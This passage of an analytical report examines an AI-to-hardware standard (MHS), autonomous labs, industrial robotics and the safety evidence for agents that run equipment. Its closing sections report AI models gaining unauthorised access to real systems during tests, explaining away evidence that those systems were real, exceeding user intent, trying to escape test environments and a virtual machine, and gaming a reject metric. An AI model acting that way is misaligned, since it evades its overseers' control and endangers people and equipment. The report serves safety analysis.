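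The University of Michigan's work is closer to MHS in purpose but is a weaker test. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that scientists and agents write down what an experiment should do, and that software check this description and translate it into commands for each device. The researchers converted a battery laboratory to this method and measured the electrical conductivity of lithium sulfate solutions at six concentrations. The result agreed with earlier studies, and the new software could skip two measurements that the old script always made. The researchers specified the experiment themselves and reported neither repeated trials nor a failure rate. The case therefore shows that the software can run these instruments, but not how an AI agent would perform with it.

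### OpenAI and Ginkgo: how much did GPT-5 contribute?

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger campaign. They asked GPT-5 to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open cells (lysate). Scientists use this method to test proteins quickly without growing living cells.

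In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed 384-well plates and a program rejected any design the machines could not carry out. Ginkgo's robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly a fluorescent test protein glowed. The data then went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Six rounds in six months used 480 plates and 29,527 recipes. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives 580 plates and 36,000 recipes for the six rounds, but in the paper those are the totals for the whole project.

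The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which came from Michael Jewett's group at Stanford University and cost $698 a gram. The $422 covers only the ingredients, not the robots, staff or AI model. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces. Stanford's mixture cost $1,676 a litre and produced 2.4 grams. The new one produced 3.04 grams, so it must have cost about $1,283 a litre.

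The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the saving:

| Change, applied in this order | Cost per gram |
|---|---|
| Stanford's recipe | $698 |
| Less lysate and DNA | $562 |
| Cheaper chemicals | $535 |
| More protein per litre | $422 |

About half of the saving comes from using less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed both amounts, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. This part of the saving is still partly due to GPT-5, because less lysate would normally mean less protein and its recipes had to make up for that. The share attributed to each change would also differ if the changes were counted in a different order.

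The increase in protein has several possible causes. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and improved their lysate preparation. GPT-5 also gained access to the web, data analysis tools and the Stanford group's paper. Performance then jumped, but how much each change contributed is unknown. The comparison relies on Stanford's published numbers. Stanford's recipe was not tested with Ginkgo's improved lysate, which would have separated the effect of the recipe from that of the preparation. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also concluded that the AI was not responsible for all of the gain.

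GPT-5's notes helped people improve the laboratory. In *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty calls first seeing a notebook entry by the model "the really wild moment". Early entries included complaints that identical wells differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

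Only two of the 480 plates had seriously flawed designs. One exceeded the permitted volume. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and filled the wells with nothing but two sugars. This 0.4% failure rate is for GPT-5 and the checking program together, since the team expected some designs to fail the check and requested twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's staff had also written all the instructions for the robots, so GPT-5 had fewer ways to make a mistake than an agent that controls instruments directly.

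The recipe has not yet been shown to work widely. The $422 figure comes from small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. In 384-well plates, the same recipe produced 0.29 grams per litre, less than a tenth of the yield in the tubes. When the team tried another of its top recipes on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly on a standard gel. OpenAI lists the single test protein and the need for experienced operators among the limitations.

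*AI杀入科学家“主场”！* (Zhang, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports a different objection from Jewett, who pointed out that the robots had run about 30,000 experiments while Stanford's students had run 1,231 by hand. The AI side had therefore tested about 24 times as many recipes. A fair comparison would give people and AI the same robots.

Ginkgo planned a contest to do that, originally between Jewett alone and OpenAI's agents. The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest That Pits OpenAI Agents* reported that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, had spent months preparing it. In September 2026, amid scientists' unease after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, Ginkgo called off the first round and opened the contest to any team. It was now to run from mid-October to the end of the year, with three proteins of increasing difficulty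 and Ginkgo's robots testing every entry. Equal access to the robots would remove the largest flaw in the February comparison, but a few teams and three proteins would still be a small sample.

OpenAI has since moved into protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by OpenAI's models attach to five different targets. The work tests the quality of the designs more than the operation of a laboratory.

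### Other companies and government programmes

Periodic Labs, founded by former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced $300 million in initial funding in September 2025. It plans to have AI propose new materials and robots make them. An early goal is to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Its founders argue that AI models need fresh experimental data, including data from failed experiments, which rarely appear in journals. The funding shows that investors find this approach plausible, but it is not a scientific result.

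Lila Sciences, which started at the biotechnology investor Flagship Pioneering, works on biology, chemistry and materials. By October 2025 it had raised $550 million to build what it calls AI Science Factories. At its launch in March 2025, it listed new antibodies, catalysts and materials for capturing carbon dioxide among its achievements. Outsiders can't tell from the launch announcement how many candidates failed or how much the AI contributed, whereas the paper on Ginkgo's proteins lets them partly check both.

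Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, built around its Gemini models. Superconductors are a target here too. The announcement contained no experimental results.

Cloud laboratories rent out automated equipment over the internet. At Emerald Cloud Lab, customers set up experiments on a web page or in code and receive the data without visiting. Ginkgo runs its Boston laboratory in a similar way and also sells its equipment. TBPN Digest's *Jason Kelly on Ginkgo Bioworks* (2026) puts one contract with the US Department of Energy at $47 million, for 115 laboratory robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The contract shows demand from one customer but is weak evidence of how much science the robots will produce.

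The Department of Energy also leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order calls for one platform that links the department's supercomputers, data and AI models with automated laboratories. It set a 270-day target for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem. A separate National Science Foundation programme provides $100 million for a national network of cloud laboratories that AI can program, according to Yang and colleagues. Both programmes are meant to build capacity, so their budgets and deadlines are not yet evidence that AI-run laboratories work better than others.

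### Owning, renting or connecting

These programmes follow three main strategies. Periodic Labs, Lila and DeepMind want their own laboratories, Ginkgo and Emerald rent theirs out, and Anthropic's MHS, like the Michigan group's software, provides a connection to equipment that other people own.

The strategies divide the costs differently. If a laboratory has fixed costs F in a year, runs N experiments and spends v on materials for each, the cost per experiment is

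F/N + v

Suppose a laboratory has fixed costs of $5 million a year and each experiment adds $10. Each experiment then costs $510 if the laboratory runs 10,000 a year, and $20 if it runs 500,000. An owner has to find enough worthwhile experiments of its own to keep its machines busy, whereas a rental laboratory can run experiments for many customers. Anthropic avoids most of the fixed costs because its users have already bought their instruments, but those users may run too few experiments to recover the cost of automation.

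Kelly argues for renting in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. Kelly says a conventional laboratory spends 95% of its money on people, space and equipment, while an automated one can spend 90% on reagents and get ten times as much data per dollar. By the formula above, this works only if N is very large. A laboratory that tries a new procedure every week would also spend much of its staff time setting up the robots, which Kelly's comparison seems to omit.

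A laboratory's owner has the most control over the quality of its experiments. The owner can choose and calibrate the instruments, handle every sample the same way and keep all the data, including data from failures. Problems in these areas cause much of the trouble in practice. But an owner can also repeat its own mistakes quickly, and the A-Lab's misidentified materials show why outside checks are necessary. The owner's discoveries may also depend on conditions peculiar to one building.

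Customers of a rental laboratory share machines that the laboratory controls. Ginkgo normally incubated the proteins for 20 hours, but when the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in for up to 30. For the first three rounds, GPT-5 did not receive the actual times, so it could have attributed the effect of a longer incubation to the recipe. Customers can also run only the procedures that the laboratory supports, and they have to ship any unusual samples to it.

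A connection layer can reach far more kinds of equipment, including instruments that no rental laboratory would buy. Yang and colleagues add that a common interface especially suits language models, because each vendor's private commands rarely appear in the models' training text. An agent could learn one set of commands and use it in many laboratories.

The supplier of that layer has little control over what happens beyond it. If an incubator's sensor has drifted, the driver will pass on its false readings, as with the loose sensor in the heater example. Safety features also differ between devices. Yang and colleagues note that many centrifuges will not spin with the lid open, while some incubators only sound an alarm and rely on other software to respond. If a driver written for the first type of device is copied to the second, nobody could be responsible for stopping the device. MHS tags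 can record such differences if someone at the laboratory knows about them.

The strategies can also be combined. Ginkgo both rents out a laboratory and sells robots, and Anthropic has its own biology laboratory. A cloud laboratory could let customers' agents connect through MHS while still doing its own scheduling and calibration. Customers would use one interface for the instruments they own and those they rent, and the laboratory's staff would remain responsible for its machines.

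## Evidence from robotics and manufacturing

Anthropic promises manufacturers the same cut in set-up time as it promises laboratories, but factories have stricter requirements. A production line may repeat one operation thousands of times a day, often near people, and it loses money whenever it stops. There is also less public evidence for manufacturing. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of collaborative robots ("cobots", arms that can work close to people), has published one demonstration of MHS. The South Korean company Doosan Robotics was testing the standard at launch.

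### Two routes to physical AI

In one approach to physical AI, a model learns to control a robot's movements from robot data. People guide a robot through a task many times while it records camera images, joint positions and sometimes forces. A vision-language-action model trained on these recordings takes the latest images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movements.

These models are too slow to compute each movement separately, so they usually return a short series of movements at once, called an action chunk. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on its Gemini Robotics model gives a delay of about 250 milliseconds between image and movement, for a robot that takes 50 commands a second. Each chunk must therefore hold at least 13 commands (0.25 × 50 = 12.5), or the arm will run out of instructions while the model is computing.

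The other approach uses a language model to send commands to machines that already control their own motion. The agent gives an arm a target position, and the arm's controller works out the path, the joint speeds and the motor currents. MHS takes this approach. It needs no robot training data, but it doesn't give a machine any new physical skills. An agent could use it to pick up a rigid bracket from a known place. Threading a soft cable through a hole is much harder to express as a list of target positions, and a model trained on demonstrations is likely to do it better.

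The two can be combined if the agent treats a learned skill as one more command, such as "insert the cable". Google built its 2025 system this way, with a reasoning model that plans a task and passes each step in words to a vision-language-action model. Hugging Face's plan to add MHS to LeRobot could allow something similar, because that library contains both trained models and software for controlling robot arms.

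An agent on top of learned skills is useful mainly because those skills fail fairly often. If a job needs ten skills in a row and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If the agent notices every failure and can retry once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the job about 98%. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first and that the failure broke nothing. Genentech's foaming wells show that this is not always so.

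### What the robot-trained models have achieved

The measured results for the three best-known programmes date from 2025, and newer models probably do better. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics averaged 79% on six long two-arm tasks, such as packing a lunch box and folding an origami fox, after extra training on each. Design World's *Robotics Handbook 2025* (2025) describes its successor, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as the company's most capable vision-language-action model at that time.

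Nvidia sells the computers that run inside robots and also supplies simulators and an open model family called GR00T. In Nvidia's own tests on a humanoid robot, the first GR00T model succeeded in 76.8% of attempts, against 46.4% for an older method trained on the same demonstrations. With a tenth of the demonstrations, it still succeeded in 42.6%. This second result is more useful to manufacturers because they have to pay people to record demonstrations.

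Hugging Face's SmolVLA, a small model trained on recordings from LeRobot users, averaged 78.3% on three tasks with a cheap desktop arm, compared with 61.7% for π0, a much larger model. The three programmes used different robots and different tasks, so their similar scores do not mean the models are equally good. All three tested in laboratories rather than on production lines.

Nvidia may come to own LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library. On the day MHS launched, Forlini reported that Nvidia was "set to purchase" Hugging Face for $13 billion. The article predates any completion of the deal, so it does not establish who owns the library now. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia, which has its own robotics platform, will own one of the early adopters of MHS.

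Robot makers are pursuing both approaches. According to a June 2026 release on Business Wire, Universal Robots developed the UR AI Trainer with the data company Scale AI. A worker guides an arm through a job such as packing smartphones, and the recordings, which include force data, can train GR00T or a similar model. The release also describes two Universal Robots arms running on GEN-1, a model from the start-up Generalist. NVIDIA says Doosan is building its "Agentic Robot OS" on NVIDIA's simulation software, models and onboard computers. Universal Robots told The Robot Report (2026) that it wanted its platform to work with "all those different AI models", so its interest in MHS does not mean it plans to work only with Anthropic.

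### Inspecting a part with two arms

Doosan is testing MHS for automated quality assurance and coordinating several robots, according to Anthropic. The company already sells equipment for quality assurance. Doosan Robotics' *Inspection* describes a system that combines cameras with torque sensors in all six joints of an arm, so it can check a part by sight, by weight or by pressing a gauge against it.

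Suppose, as an invented example, that two such arms inspect one metal bracket every 30 seconds. The first arm lifts the bracket in front of a camera, and the second pushes a gauge into a hole to check its width. Before production starts, an agent could read the reference files for the arms and the camera, propose an order for the checks, write the script and try it slowly on a few brackets. The customer's drawing sets the permitted width of the hole, which the agent should not be able to change. Otherwise, an agent told to reduce the number of rejected parts could do so by accepting bad ones, much as the models in the simulated optical experiments raised their scores without improving anything.

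Once the line is running, most decisions have to be made faster than an agent can respond. Suppose the gauge catches the edge of the hole while moving at 50 millimetres per second, and the force rises by 20 newtons for each further millimetre. A controller that checks the force every two milliseconds, as Universal Robots' e-Series arms can, gets its next reading after 0.1 millimetres, when the force has risen by 2 newtons. An agent might take five seconds to respond. In that time the arm would travel another 250 millimetres if nothing stopped it, but it would crush the bracket or trip its protective stop long before then.

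The agent could still do useful work while the line runs. If 1% of the brackets are bad, and the station catches 99% of those but also rejects 1% of the good ones, then 10,000 brackets produce 198 rejects, half of them good. At 120 brackets an hour, that is about one reject every 25 minutes, which gives the agent plenty of time to examine the images, request a second measurement and look for a pattern. If rejects suddenly increase, it can have the arms measure a reference bracket of known size. A wrong reading would point to a fault in the station, while a correct one would suggest that a machine earlier in the line is making bad parts.

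| Job | Where it belongs | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the checks and write the script | Agent, with an engineer's approval | Hours, before production |
| Examine a rejected bracket | Agent | About 25 minutes |
| Keep the arms out of each other's way | Factory controller | Milliseconds |
| Limit the force on the gauge | Arm's own controller | 2 milliseconds |
| Stop for a person who comes too close | Certified safety system | A fixed maximum, usually well under a second |

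### What factories already use

The factory controller in this example would normally be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a fixed program and sets its outputs, typically every few milliseconds. Engineers choose PLCs more for their worst-case response time than for their average speed. If the second arm must not enter until the first has left, a signal that usually arrives in 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second could cause a collision. A language model's response time depends on how much it writes and, when it runs in a data centre, on the network and other customers' demand. A faster model would shorten the average delay but would not guarantee a maximum.

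OPC UA, the industrial standard on which the laboratory profile LADS is based, works mostly one level higher. It lets a PLC, a robot and the factory's planning software share named, typed values, such as a part count or an alarm. ROS 2, an open-source framework common in robotics research, connects the programs within a robot system. One program can publish camera images, another can subscribe to them, and a third can start a long movement, follow its progress and cancel it.

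Like OPC UA, MHS describes devices, and like ROS 2, it lets programs find and command them. Its plain-language notes would be new to most factories, but connecting agents to robots is not new. *AgenticROS*, a project on the Open Robotics forum, already links ROS to Claude and Google's Gemini without MHS. A manufacturer with a working OPC UA network would probably add MHS on top of it and leave its PLCs unchanged.

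In September 2026, less than three weeks after MHS launched, Universal Robots announced its Gen 7 robot platform. The Japanese version of the announcement, *ユニバーサルロボット、フィジカルAI対応の第7世代協働ロボットプラットフォーム「Gen 7」を発表* (2026), lists connections to PLCs, planning software and vision systems, along with ROS 2 and optional OPC UA. It describes the platform as ready for physical AI but does not mention MHS. The omission is understandable because MHS is still in preview, but it also means that customers can buy the new robots and connect them to AI software without the standard.

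### Certification and downtime

The safety functions of Gen 7 meet "performance level d, category 3" of the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and category 3 means that no single fault may disable the protection. Engineers can calculate this failure rate from the known failure rates of the components and how one channel backs up another.

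There is no comparable calculation for a language model, and testing is a poor substitute. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a million per hour would take three million failure-free hours, or 342 years. A thousand robots running in parallel could finish in about four months, but a new version of the model might behave differently and would need a new test. It is far easier to keep the agent out of the safety function.

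In *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots*, Anders Billesø Beck, Universal Robots' vice president of technology, explains that the company's existing safety system remained in control underneath MHS during its test. The limits in MHS added a layer that could stop the agent earlier, or keep it from reaching the point where the safety system had to act.

The distinction has legal consequences in Europe, where a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. TNW argues that an MHS file that limits an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, and that whoever writes it may have made a regulated safety component. The argument is plausible if people rely on the file for protection, but weaker if a certified system would still stop the arm when the MHS limit failed, as in Universal Robots' arrangement. The regulation's strictest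 AI rules also cover safety components that change their behaviour through machine learning, whereas a speed limit in a file is a fixed number that a driver enforces.

Engineers assess the safety of a complete robot workcell, including its tools, its parts and the people nearby, because a certificate for the arm does not cover everything the arm might do. An arm that is safe with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a knife. The recently updated American robot safety standards, summarised by Design World, also cover robots, applications and workcells. Beck hopes that manufacturers will be able to give a cell a new task by describing it in words. The software may well allow that, but if the new task involves a heavier part or a sharper tool, someone has to reassess the risks before production starts.

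Factories also need much higher success rates than laboratories. The inspection station handles 2,880 brackets a day. If its cycles succeeded 99.3% of the time, as QuEra's laser script did, it would fail about 20 times a day. At five minutes per failure, it would be down for 100 minutes, or 7% of the day. To fail only once a week, it would have to succeed in 99.995% of cycles. With the 77–79% success rate of the robot-trained models above, it would fail more than 600 times a day, although a factory would use such a model on a narrower task and train it for longer.

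Scripts avoid part of this problem because they do not need the agent in every cycle. They also keep working when the internet connection fails or when an AI company retires the model that wrote them, which matters because a factory may keep a machine for 15 years.

### Universal Robots' demonstration and Doosan's tests

At Universal Robots' headquarters, Claude Opus 4.8, working through Claude Code, found four cobots on a network and identified what each could do. It then followed plain-language instructions to run the cobots as a single cell, handing objects to one another. Staff could ask it to improve the flow as they watched. The company has not tried the same with mobile robots.

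Beck writes that "nothing was given in advance", but he says in his summary that the agent received four separate robot applications, so it may have joined existing programs rather than written all of them. That is still real integration work, and Beck calls the test the strongest evidence the company has seen that an agent could eventually take on much of it. The word "eventually" is warranted, because Universal Robots calls the test a proof of concept and has not published how many attempts the agent needed, how long the set-up took, how often a handover failed or how an experienced engineer would have compared. Beck also writes that the system runs "reliably and deterministically" once it reaches a steady state, but he gives no figures.

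Doosan Robotics has published less about MHS, but its *High-Tech AI Robots* (2026) describes how manufacturers should judge such systems. The paper appeared two days before the launch and does not mention the standard. It recommends that AI select among validated actions within set limits. It also warns that a good demonstration does not prove reliable production, and advises customers to test speed, accuracy, safety and uptime. Universal Robots' demonstration has no published results on any of these measures.

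Searches in early December 2026, including one in Korean, found no production-line results with MHS from either company. The lack of results is weak evidence that MHS fails in manufacturing, because three months is a short time in that field and factories may not publish successful trials. But no measurement yet supports Anthropic's "hours or minutes" claim for manufacturing.

Other suppliers make similar promises without a language model. Inbolt sells a vision system that lets an arm find parts without a fixture holding them in place. Its chief executive, Rudy Cohen, says in the Gen 7 announcement that customers can start it up in hours instead of weeks. The system runs directly on the new controller, and *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots’ Gen 7 controller* (Wessling, 2026) lists uses from driving screws to unloading pallets. Factories are already buying this kind of narrower AI.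 *Pailton Engineering expands factory automation with cobots and AI inspection systems* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the British maker of steering systems is adding two cobots and three AI vision systems at its Coventry plant.

Conventional cobots can also reach very high quality, which limits how much MHS could add. The car-parts maker Kwangjin uses Doosan's robots for assembly, inspection and riveting. *Kwangjin Achieves Near-Zero Defects with Doosan Cobots* (Park, Yoo and Lim, June 2026) reported that defects there had almost disappeared. Three months earlier, *Doosan to Supply Large-Scale Robot Solutions to Kwangjin* (Doosan Robotics, 2026) had announced an agreement for more than 100 further robot systems. Both accounts come from Doosan's website and predate the launch of MHS. An agent could hardly reduce defects much further on such a line, so to be useful it would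 have to save time in setting up or changing the work.

The benefit of faster set-up depends on how often the work changes. If an agent cuts the set-up of a line from 80 hours to 8, and the line then makes the same part for 30,000 hours, the 72 hours saved are about 0.2% of its working life. A small manufacturer that changes products every month could save up to 864 hours a year, if every change needed a full set-up. Beck expects AI agents to make robots more accessible to manufacturers in general, including small ones. However, a company that changes products every month would also have to repeat the risk assessment more often.

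## Safety tests, incidents and expert judgement

An AI agent that runs physical equipment can cause harm in several ways that call for different protections. It may make a mistake, such as pushing a plate against a closed door, and damage a machine, spoil a sample or hurt someone. It may understand its task but do something its instructions don't allow. Or it may obey someone who wants to use the equipment to harm others. Nearly all the published safety evidence on MHS concerns mistakes.

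### What the protections depend on

Agents work within a device's limits, interlocks and emergency stops by default, but neither Universal Robots nor Strands Agents says who can change that default. Some protections work regardless of what the model does, and others rely on its judgement.

| Protection | What enforces it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a setting | MHS driver | Someone having chosen the right number |
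| Interlock | Driver or machine | A working sensor, and someone having foreseen the hazard |
| Emergency stop | Machine's hardware, or a command over the network | A person or sensor noticing the danger in time |
| Plain-language warning | Only the agent's judgement | The agent reading and following it |
| Human approval | Software that waits for consent, or only the agent's choice to ask | A person who knows enough to refuse |

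A driver's limit can itself be wrong. AB Dynamics' *EHSR 04 Important Safety Instructions Driving Robots* (2024), a guide to robots that drive test vehicles, warns that excessively large limits can "effectively disable an important safety function". With MHS, the information behind a limit may come from the manufacturer, the laboratory, or an agent that interviewed a user and filled in the tags. If the user types 800 instead of 80 for the heater in the earlier example, the driver will enforce 800. A second person should check the reference file, especially when an agent helped write it.

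Microsoft's *5.1 Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have an independent emergency stop that halts all motion and other hazardous functions. The AWS software lets an agent send a stop command to every robot on its network, but the command can't reach a robot that has lost its connection, and an agent that caused the danger may be slow to notice it. A network stop can therefore add to a hard-wired one but not replace it.

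Someone also has to be there to press the stop button. AB Dynamics tells the operator inside a test vehicle to stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over by releasing a switch. Anthropic advertises round-the-clock experiments, and a laboratory may have nobody ready to intervene at night. Sensors would then have to trigger the stop, and they detect only the dangers they were installed to detect.

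Human approval is a stronger safeguard if the software refuses to send a command until a person consents. The public descriptions of MHS do not mention such a step. QuEra's agent often paused for confirmation, but the model determined when to ask, and another model might ask less often. People can also undermine approval, as in the Toronto chemistry experiment, where someone raised the agent's measurement budget by editing the database directly.

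### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon team tested some of these protections before its dye experiment. According to noze, the team created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. If a busy reader is detected only halfway through a run, the arm may already be holding a plate and a reaction may be under way.

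Six successes are still very few. If the system blocks any one fault with probability p, it blocks six out of six with probability p⁶. The exact two-sided 95% interval extends down to the value at which that result would have a probability of only 2.5%:

p⁶ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.54

The result is consistent with a true blocking rate of about 54% to 100%. The Wilson formula, which suited QuEra's 700 trials, would give a lower bound of 61%, but it is less cautious with so few trials. The team would need to block 368 faults without a miss to raise the exact lower bound to 99%.

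Even this calculation overstates what the test shows, because it treats the six faults as a random sample of everything that can go wrong. The team chose them, and people naturally choose faults they have already thought of. If the checks are ordinary code, the system probably catches a missing plate every time or never. In that case, the test shows that six particular checks work but gives hardly any information about faults that nobody wrote a check for.

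All six faults were also present before the run began, so the test did not cover any that arise during it, such as a plate slipping from the gripper, a camera failing between two steps or a sample starting to foam. None of the six was a dangerous command from the agent, such as a request for 95 °C from a heater limited to 80 °C. The team also wrote its own drivers and coordinating software, so the result is better evidence about that team's work than about MHS drivers in general.

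The test was still worth doing, and noze calls it the only published evidence from the pilots on safe behaviour. A stronger test would have an outsider choose the faults, introduce some during a run, and repeat each one. It would also count false alarms, because staff tend to switch off a check that keeps stopping good experiments.

### Small errors that pass every check

Kaoutar El Maghraoui of IBM has raised the concern that a physical error too small to trip any limit can still ruin an experiment. Once the wrong liquid is in a well, no one can undo it the way a programmer restores an old version of a file.

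Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a liquid handler makes ten twofold dilutions in a row and carries over 2% too little liquid each time. Each step multiplies the concentration by 0.98/1.98, or about 0.495, instead of 0.5. After ten steps the solution is only

(0.495/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 90%

as strong as it should be. No command has exceeded a limit and no device has reported a fault. The readings would still fit a curve almost perfectly, so the R² check that led the Carnegie Mellon agent to discard a plate would not catch the problem. A sample of known concentration on the same plate would.

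Agents also add small errors of their own, such as running the right tool on the wrong molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026) compared its programming agent for drug discovery with three general coding agents on a large set of tasks. DrugCoding failed 232 evaluations, against 1,040 for OpenAI's Codex, 1,133 for Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,290 for Kimi. All three general agents got the molecule wrong far more often than the tool. Claude Code, for example, had 60 failures in choosing tools, but in 398 actions it chose the correct tool and gave it the wrong molecule or pair of molecules. These figures are counts rather than rates, and they come from DrugCoding's developers.

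Agents built for science did better in a second test, where Claude Science failed 13 evaluations, Rosalind Workbench 15 and DrugCoding 8. None of those failures involved a crash or a badly formed command, so the software reported no error. The laboratory equivalent is a valid pipetting command sent to the wrong well, which an MHS driver would carry out because the volume, speed and position are all within their limits.

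The harm an agent's error causes depends on what the agent does next. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a case that began with a routine question about whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going, so a wrong answer could become the basis for the next decision.

*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) shows how this can happen. An agent had to predict the product of a chemical reaction and then calculate several of the product's properties. Its prediction was unreliable, which made the later calculations unstable, but the agent repeated similar calculations instead of revisiting the prediction. Claude did much the same when it retried in Genentech's foaming wells. A different kind of agent, which plans the whole task before committing to individual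 steps, checked the product first. This comparison is a single case study in a paper that favours the second kind of agent.

*Mozi* (2026) proposes a remedy that does not depend on the type of model. It divides drug-discovery work into stages and lets the next stage begin only when the results so far meet set quality criteria. Without such a check, an agent that picks the wrong form of a protein at the start can use hours of computing time on results that are all invalid. A laboratory could add similar checks by measuring a reference sample before it uses a scarce one. MHS limits apply to individual devices, so these checks would probably have to be part of the software that runs the whole experiment.

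Anthropic is responding to concerns like El Maghraoui's by limiting access during the preview, building safety evaluations with its launch partners and preparing a "physical safety roadmap". Of these measures, the evaluations are the most relevant to small errors. Limiting access reduces the number of laboratories exposed but does not make those laboratories safer, and Anthropic describes the roadmap mainly as a defence against misuse. According to Strands Agents, Anthropic and Janelia are still validating the safety design during the preview, so early users are working with protections that have not been fully tested.

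Later accounts from Universal Robots and AWS explain how the limits are supposed to work but do not report how often a limit stopped an agent or failed to. The elmerdata.ai blog reported that a search found no independent security evaluation. The findings Anthropic has promised to release with the open standard would be far more useful if they included counts of dangerous commands, near misses and wrongly blocked runs.

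### Agents that exceed their instructions

Better models should make fewer physical mistakes, and Isola expects many researchers to test language models as robot operators this year. But greater capability does not ensure that an agent follows its instructions, and it may make the agent better at finding ways around an obstacle. The evidence on this risk comes from agents working on computers rather than in laboratories.

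On 30 July 2026, four weeks before it announced MHS, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests for which the testers had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards.

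Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published four days after the MHS launch, attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. In the July cases, a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left internet access open. Anthropic's preliminary investigation also found faults in the models. They may have explained away evidence that they had reached real systems, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. *Five Things* (2026), from the newsletter mattsbiodefense, reports that the models reacted differently to such evidence. One carried on, one reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped on its own.

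These incidents don't show how often agents would fail in laboratories. Hacking exercises reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. An agent measuring protein has much less reason to look for a way around an obstacle. But milder forms of the behaviour appear in ordinary work. An earlier issue of mattsbiodefense quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 Sol as "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals", to the point of exceeding what the user intended. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, though not enough to affect the decision to release it. An agent has to operate a computer to use an instrument that can be controlled only through an on-screen program.

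Training seems to influence how severely an agent misbehaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. A laboratory that changes the model behind its MHS agent should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the drivers stay the same.

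Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An MHS driver could also become the only layer of defence. The computer where an agent runs its code may also contain the manufacturer's control software, which bypasses the driver and its limits. A laboratory can reduce this risk by putting the driver on a separate computer and letting only the driver communicate with the device. A virtual machine, which separates programs within one computer, is a weaker barrier. TNW cites its earlier report that Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, could escape from a virtual machine on a Mac.

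Anthropic now advises testers to instruct a model, for example not to use the internet, rather than claim that the internet is unavailable. That claim was false in the July incidents, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. The advice is also relevant to MHS reference files, which consist largely of claims about equipment, some of which will go out of date. The AWS software allows simulated and real robots on the same network, and a programmer can switch an agent from one to the other by changing a single setting. An agent that mistook a real arm for a simulated one might try a movement to see whether it caused a collision.

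The company has also built a monitor for its tests that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That works well when the agent is confined to a computer, but in a laboratory, an agent that is stopped while a heater is on leaves the heater on. Each device therefore needs a safe state to return to when the agent stops. Someone has to decide what that state is, because switching off a heater protects the building but may destroy the sample. Anthropic also advises testers to make sure that every task is possible, because agents often look for another route when one is blocked. A laboratory can't guarantee this because instruments often fail, so its agent needs clear permission to give up and report the failure.

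### People who intend harm

Limits that prevent accidents do little against deliberate misuse, because a harmful procedure can stay within every speed and temperature limit. The main concern is biology, where automated equipment can supply part of the practical laboratory skill that an untrained person can't get from written instructions. A study of how much a chatbot helps novices at an ordinary bench would therefore not measure what they could do with a robotic laboratory. The published accounts of the MHS pilots do not describe any test with a user who meant harm.

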